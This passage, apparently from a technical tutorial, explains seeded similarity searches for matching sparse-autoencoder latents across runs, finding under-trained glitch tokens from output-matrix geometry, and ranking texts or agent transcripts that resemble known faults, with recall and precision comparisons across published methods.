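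If a seed has no close match, the researcher can measure how much of its direction lies in the span of a few candidates from the other dictionary. The candidates must be few because a whole dictionary spans the entire activation space, which contains every seed. In the plane, for example, two latents from the second run are enough to span every latent from the first.

### Dividing one latent among several

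A seed may also lack a single counterpart because the other dictionary has split it into several latents. The transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues allows for this. Each latent's weight is its average squared activation as a share of the dictionary's total, and the plan moves all the weight of one dictionary onto the other. The algorithm tries to move weight between latents whose activations are as similar as possible overall, with a small penalty that favours spreading the weight out.

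If P_jk is the weight moved from latent j to latent k, and a_j is the total weight of latent j, the fraction of j assigned to k is

$$T_{jk} = \frac{P_{jk}}{a_j}$$

Suvorikova and colleagues analyze a clean split, where a single latent with activation z in one dictionary corresponds to several latents in the other. Each of these has the same decoder direction as the original and the same activation z, but is active only on a separate part of the inputs. If one part accounts for a share s of the original latent's squared activation, the plan assigns the latent for that part a fraction s, and that latent's activation similarity to the original is √s.

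| How the seed splits | Fraction assigned to each part | Activation similarity of each part |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal parts | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| One large and one small part | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.89 and 0.45 |
| Four equal parts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten equal parts | 0.10 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.7, a search for single matches finds both latents when the seed splits evenly in two, but none when it splits evenly in four. In the four-way case, the search would return no counterpart for the seed, although the four latents together reproduce it exactly. This calculation includes only the latents involved in the split. In a whole dictionary, other latents also take some of the weight, so the fractions will be less tidy.

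Two of their SAEs for the tiny children's-story model each had a latent with "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top tokens. On stories about families, the plan assigned 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's weight. The rest corresponds to other latents. A search starting from the first latent therefore finds what looks like an almost complete counterpart, but a search starting from the second finds one that covers only about half of it.

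These fractions can change with the texts. In 91 of 120 tests, they differed significantly between stories about families and stories about animals. Suvorikova and colleagues also caution that a high fraction does not establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output. Because the plan must assign all the weight, a latent with no counterpart still gets partners, so the researcher should count only the weight that goes to partners above a minimum similarity.

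A plan for two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each has 268 million entries, which is excessive for one seed. A simpler check is to add up the activations of several candidates and compare the sum with the seed's activation. In a clean split, the parts' activations add up exactly to the seed's, so the similarity rises to 1.

### Does a missing counterpart mean that the seed was an artefact?

A neuron is part of its model by construction, so a missing counterpart in another model can only show that the neuron is peculiar to its own. A latent comes from a second round of training on the model's activations, so one without a counterpart might be an artifact of that training.

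Several results give reason to be suspicious of latents that do not recur. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often, and this still affected the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, most of the stable latents disappeared.

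Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from the lack of overlap that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, and that another training run may divide them differently without either being wrong. Some of the latents without a counterpart had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description was 86.5 per cent accurate at identifying which texts activated it. The latent's cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

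A clear description is weaker evidence than it seems, because latents from the random GPT-2 could also get high scores for their descriptions. Such a latent may respond consistently to a certain word only because the word is in the input, so its description can be correct without describing anything the model has learned. The shared subspaces are better evidence that many unstable latents reflect something real, even if their exact directions are arbitrary.

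Much of the disagreement arises because researchers check different numbers of other runs. If a latent has a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, it will be missing from one other run 75 per cent of the time, but from all of eight other runs only 10 per cent of the time. Failing to find a counterpart in one other run is therefore hardly evidence of anything. The definition of a counterpart matters too. Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and the decoder to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder, which may be one reason the latter found fewer latents that never recurred.

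A researcher who needs latents that recur across training runs can combine dictionaries from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from independent dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. But that training also made some of its latents less likely to reappear, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. A seed latent that is missing from the pooled dictionary may still be useful. Ablating it in its own model, with the same controls as for any other candidate, tests this more directly.

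## Finding output tokens and texts like known faulty ones

A language model's output matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and a researcher can also use a row as a seed to search for faulty tokens. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually gets its vocabulary from one collection of text, and the model then trains on another. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's, it gets a token that rarely appears in the model's training text. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens if they make the model behave oddly. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, show a model that describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when asked about the glitch token "fortawesome".

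In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for under-trained tokens in many models, starting from tokens they knew to be unused. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known glitch token. The search is a good worked example because its recall is known for one model, where they ran the confirming test on the whole vocabulary and not just on the candidates.

### Why unused tokens point the same way

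At each position the model produces a final activation vector h. The logit of token i is the inner product of h with that token's row uᵢ, and the model converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. In its simplest form, one training step with step size η changes row i by

$$\Delta u_i = \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h$$

where yᵢ is 1 if token i comes next and 0 if it does not. For a token that never occurs in the training text, yᵢ is always 0, so every step subtracts a small multiple of h from its row. The vectors h vary with the text but have a large part in common. Over many steps the subtractions of that common part add up, and all the unused rows end up pointing away from it.

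Land and Bartolo attribute the same result to the training objective, under which the best prediction for an unused token is a probability of zero in every context. A model can achieve this by keeping a constant vector in h and the negative of that vector in the rows for unused tokens, which lowers their logits regardless of the text.

The push does not have to be large to hide the random starting weights. Two unused rows that start at (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) are at right angles. If training adds (0, −1) to both, they become (0.1, −0.9) and (−0.1, −0.9), with a cosine of 0.98. When a token occurs a few times, training also moves its row towards h in those contexts, so the row lies a little further from the unused rows. This distance is therefore a rough measure of how much training the token has had.

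### The search, step by step

1. **Choose the seeds.** Some vocabularies contain placeholder tokens that developers reserved and never used. Many output matrices also have a few more rows than the vocabulary has tokens, and no text can ever produce those.
2. **Average them.** If S is the set of seeds, the mean seed vector is

$$\bar u = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} u_i$$

3. **Rank the vocabulary.** The score of each token is its cosine distance from the mean, with the smallest distances first:

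$$D(i) = 1 - \cos(u_i, \bar u)$$

4. **Cut the list.** The closest 2 per cent become candidates.
5. **Test the candidates.** Land and Bartolo gave the model prompts built to make it repeat the candidate. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on all of them.

Averaging works well for these seeds because they cluster around one direction, unlike the months in Mistral-7B. The prompting test complements the ranking because it measures behaviour instead of weights.

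### The results for OLMo

OLMo v1.7, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, was the model given the full test. Of its 49,575 tokens, 191 failed the prompting test. The 2 per cent cutoff gave 993 candidates.

| How the tokens are ranked | Confirmed among 993 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance from the mean seed | 177 | 18% | 93% |
| Length of the token's input vector | 175 | 18% | 92% |
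| At random | about 4 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Perfectly | 191 | 19% | 100% |

Land and Bartolo rely on the input-vector score, which needs no seeds, for models like OLMo, where the input and output matrices are separate. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, training changes a token's input vector only when the token occurs, so unused tokens tend to have short input vectors. The main table in *Fishing for Magikarp* gives 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo, which matches the count for a version of the cosine score that first subtracts the average row. The differences between 175, 177 and 178 are too small to favour any of the three scores.

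The precision is only 18 per cent because the list is long. Only 191 tokens fail the test, so no ranking could give a list of 993 a precision above 19 per cent. The 2 per cent cut is deliberately generous, which is reasonable here because a few short prompts are enough to check each candidate. It would be a bad cut if each check took someone an hour.

The recall figure is only the share of tokens that failed the prompting test which the ranking also found, and a token can fail that test for reasons other than rarity. For example, a word fragment may appear often in the training data but almost never on its own, so the model may fail to produce it alone.

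### Seeds that mislead

A list of unused tokens can include some that the model saw in training. Land and Bartolo give the example of a mask token, which stands for a hidden word in some kinds of training. It may have occurred in the training data even though it looks like a leftover from another kind of model. If it did, its row has a direction of its own.

The damage depends on the length of the misleading row. Suppose four unused rows have length 1 and point the same way, and a fifth seed is the row of a trained token at right angles to them. If the fifth row also has length 1, the mean still has a cosine of 0.97 with the unused direction. If it has length 3, the cosine drops to 0.80, and tokens that resemble the mask token move up the ranking. Rescaling every seed to length 1 before averaging prevents this, as does comparing each seed with the average of the others and investigating any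 that differ sharply.

People who train their own models can avoid the problem by using seed tokens that are certain to be unused. *MUTANT* (2025), which is about tokenizers for many languages, adds a few dummy tokens that never occur in the training data and averages their vectors. The nearest neighbours of the average are potential glitch tokens, and the paper reports far fewer of them with its own tokenizer than with a standard one of similar size. These are only candidates, so a prompting test like Land and Bartolo's would strengthen the comparison.

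### GlitchHunter's repeated clustering

Other methods look for glitch tokens without any known examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, noticed that these tokens lie close together in the embedding space, where each token has a vector. Their tool, GlitchHunter, exploits this in a loop:

1. Link every token to its 50 nearest neighbours.
2. Divide the resulting network into clusters.
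3. Test a random 5 per cent of the tokens in each cluster on the model.
4. Keep the clusters whose samples contain enough glitch tokens and discard the others.
5. Repeat with the remaining tokens until no more drop out, then report all of them.

Li and colleagues set the required share of glitch tokens to zero, so one in the sample was presumably enough. On eight models, GlitchHunter had an average precision of 99.4 per cent and a recall of 63.2 per cent. It took 41 to 124 minutes per model, while testing every token took 237 to 644 minutes.

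Small samples probably explain part of the missing recall. If 10 of the 100 tokens in a cluster are faulty, a sample of five misses all of them 58 per cent of the time, and the whole cluster is discarded. The precision is more surprising, because GlitchHunter never individually tests most of the tokens it reports. The recall figures also look odd. One baseline picks half the vocabulary at random, so it should find half of the glitch tokens, but its average recall in the paper is only 39 per cent.

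A later comparison in *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was much less favourable. It counted how many of each method's first 1,000 tokens were really glitch tokens.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61 | 100 | 319 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25 | 664 | 568 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 6 | 110 | 219 |
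| Average of ten models | 40.9 | 553.9 | 612.0 |

For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues had reported about 1,494 glitch tokens and no false matches. They counted as a glitch token any token that the model could not repeat, spell or measure the length of, while Wu and colleagues counted only those that it failed to repeat in three differently worded prompts. GlitchHunter also returns an unordered set, so the method doesn't determine which tokens are its "first 1,000". These differences could explain much of the gap, but GlitchHunter is unlikely to reach 99 per cent precision under a strict definition.

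### Other searches without seeds

GlitchMiner uses the model's uncertainty. When Wu and colleagues asked a model to repeat a glitch token, its next-token probabilities were spread over many possibilities. They measured the spread by the entropy

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t)$$

which is zero if the model is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. Computing it for every token would take as many runs as testing them all. GlitchMiner instead starts from one token, estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours from the gradient, and checks the eight with the highest estimates. The one with the highest actual entropy becomes the next starting point. So although nobody has to supply a seed, each step is a small similarity search from a promising token. The estimate is accurate only for nearby vectors, and larger neighbourhoods generally gave worse results.

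The best method depends on the model. In Llama 2, GlitchMiner found three times as many glitch tokens as Land and Bartolo's ranking. In Llama 3.1, it found fewer than the ranking in the first 1,000 tokens but more in the first 2,000 (1,164 to 935).

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, uses only the output matrix. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix in terms of a set of perpendicular directions, with a singular value S for the strength of each. If U is the matrix of token weights on these directions, the score of token v is

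$$\mathrm{WPS}(v) = \sum_k S_k\,|U_{vk}|$$

Each product is one coordinate of the token's row along these directions, so the score is essentially the row's length. A low score marks a token as a candidate, much as a short input vector does in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-120B, reserved entries had the lowest scores, followed by a group that included Chinese gambling spam and a glitch token users already knew about. In Gemma-2-2B, the lowest scores were mostly for single characters and control codes, which Miyashita does not regard as glitch tokens in the usual sense.

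Miyashita proposes flagging every token more than two standard deviations below the average. This flagged 4.88 per cent of the vocabulary for GPT-OSS-120B, 3.87 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.17 per cent for Gemma-2-2B. But about 2.3 per cent of any bell curve lies that far below its average, so the rule would flag thousands of tokens even in a vocabulary with no faulty ones. The Gemma figure is no higher than this 2.3 per cent. Miyashita did not measure precision or recall and calls the cut-off a rule of thumb.

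*LiteToken* (2026) looks in the tokenizer for a common cause of the problem. Many tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones. A fragment such as "includ" may be frequent while the tokenizer is being built, but once "include" and "including" have their own tokens, the fragment is hardly ever used. The method flags fragments that become far less frequent by the end of this process, unless they still combine with many different neighbours. It can therefore find suspect tokens before anyone trains a model, but it cannot show that a particular model mishandles them.

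When many glitch tokens are already known, another option is to train a classifier. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that glitch tokens change attention patterns and activations in a model's middle layers. Their method trains a classifier on these signals from glitch tokens collected in advance. Wu and colleagues left GlitchProber out of their comparison because it needs those labelled examples.

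### How the test changes the count

Tang and colleagues tested ten models on every token in their vocabularies, asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The number of "glitch tokens" depends heavily on which of these tasks are used to define them.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Fail repetition | Fail repetition or spelling | Fail any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
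| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 16,579 | 22,026 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 13,488 | 15,878 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 23,706 | 29,451 |

The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, but the larger one fails at least one task on 28 per cent fewer tokens and fails repetition on only 14 per cent fewer. Spelling and counting evidently depend more on general ability, so repetition is the better test for confirming that a token is under-trained. Tang and colleagues argue that failures to count characters are still evidence about particular tokens, since the models count the characters of most tokens correctly.

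These counts also show why a fixed cut can miss most faulty tokens. The closest 2 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary would be about 4,970 tokens, so even a perfect ranking would find only 29 per cent of the 16,884 that fail repetition. Fewer would fail Land and Bartolo's test, because giving a token a probability of at least 1 per cent is easier than repeating it exactly. But Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, where 1,893 of the first 2,000 tokens in Land and Bartolo's ranking were glitch tokens, so there must be many more further down the list. It is better to keep testing down the ranking in batches until few candidates in a batch fail.

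### Ranking whole texts by example

A researcher may also have a few faulty outputs, such as replies in which a chatbot flatters the user, and want to find similar ones in a large collection. A text-embedding model can turn each text into a vector. As with tokens, the researcher then averages the examples' vectors and takes the texts closest to the average as candidates. The researcher can instead build each text's vector with an SAE, by combining each latent's activations over the text into one number.

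Texts are harder to search for than tokens because a text's topic usually affects its vector more than the fault does. Suppose each topic adds a strength of 4 along its own direction, flattery adds a strength of 2 along a separate direction, and the seeds are all flattering replies about poems. An ordinary reply about a poem then has a cosine of 0.89 with the seeds' average, while a flattering reply about computer code has a cosine of only 0.20. The search would return every reply about poems before any flattering reply about code.

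Drawing the seeds from more topics helps because averaging partly cancels out the topics but not the flattery. With these strengths, a flattering reply on a new topic ranks above an ordinary reply on one of the seeds' topics only if the seeds cover at least five topics equally.

With SAE vectors, another remedy is to drop the entries for topics and compare the texts on the rest, since each entry belongs to one latent. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* similarly keeps only the latents related to reasoning when it groups texts by reasoning style. An ordinary embedding has no such labelled entries, so the usual alternative is to give the embedding model an instruction specifying which property matters.

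The same paper tests how well SAE vectors can rank texts by properties such as tone, formatting and style of reasoning. It uses six collections of 10,000 texts each, including chatbot prompts and replies, the reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1, biology abstracts and short stories. The SAE vectors generally matched or beat the alternatives. They worked best on chat replies, reasoning and general documents, which resemble the chat data the SAE was trained on. Someone searching legal contracts or medical notes should therefore check the method on a few known cases first.

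Even when the overall score is good, the researcher can check what the false matches have in common by sorting them by whether they share the seeds' topic, a phrase, or neither. If 14 of 20 false matches are about poems but only 5 per cent of the collection is, their topic is causing the matches. A shared watermark can also cause false matches between generated images.

### Model judges and written descriptions

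Long transcripts of AI agents are hard to compare by vectors because the fault may take up only a few lines out of thousands. A language model can instead read each transcript and judge it against a description of the fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses this approach to find tests that went wrong because a tool or website was unavailable. The model scores each transcript from 0 (no evidence of trouble) to 3 (an outage that made the agent fail).

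A description can be just as ambiguous as an example. Under these instructions, a single connection error is enough for a score of 2, even if the agent worked around it and completed the task. That suits someone checking whether a benchmark is reliable. But if the seed is a transcript in which an outage ruined the result, most transcripts that score 2 will be false matches, and only a score of 3 should count as a match.

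Matched pairs can also test whether a judge responds to the fault itself, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) makes them automatically. One language model reads a transcript and plans a series of edits that would make it break or satisfy the judge's criteria. Another rewrites the chosen messages one by one, keeping them consistent with the earlier changes, and a third can check the result. The edited transcript keeps the original's task and most of its wording, so a judge that relies on topic will give both versions the same score. But the edits may add other cues, such as a change of tone, so it helps to include some transcripts with edits that should not affect the score.

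### How narrow a fault is

Broad labels are a poor substitute for finding failures similar to a seed example. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 explained failures of AI agents in 347 test environments and produced 536 descriptions of what went wrong. For 961 of the failures, it compared groups based on such descriptions with eight fixed categories. The 264 failures in the category for incomplete work belonged to 163 different groups.

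The largest group had 11 failures. Suppose all 11 were in the "incomplete" category, and a search started from one of them and returned everything else in that category. Only 10 of the 263 results would belong to the same group, a precision of about 4 per cent. Searches from most other failures in the category would be less precise, since it averaged only 1.6 failures per group. Some groups may describe the same fault in different words, so the true precision could be higher.

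Descriptions can also be too narrow. One of ProbeAgent's descriptions covers agents that have to deliver a JSON file but keep doing research until time runs out and never create it. The file format may be essential to this failure, or it may just be something the examples had in common. Giving the same agent a similar task that requires a spreadsheet would help settle this. If the agent fails in the same way, a search limited to JSON files would miss many matches.

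### Estimating what a text search missed

Land and Bartolo could measure recall because a computer can test 49,575 tokens. To estimate recall for transcripts, someone usually has to read a sample of those the search did not return. Suppose a search of 10,000 transcripts returns 200, of which 40 have the fault. The researcher then reads 300 of the other 9,800, chosen at random, and finds 3 more. That suggests the search missed about 98 faulty transcripts and found about 29 per cent of them.

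The estimate is rough. With 3 cases in 300, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 284 missed transcripts, which puts recall between 12 and 67 per cent. But it can reveal a failure that the 200 returned transcripts cannot. The three new cases are also useful as seeds, because they have the fault but were too unlike the original examples to be found.
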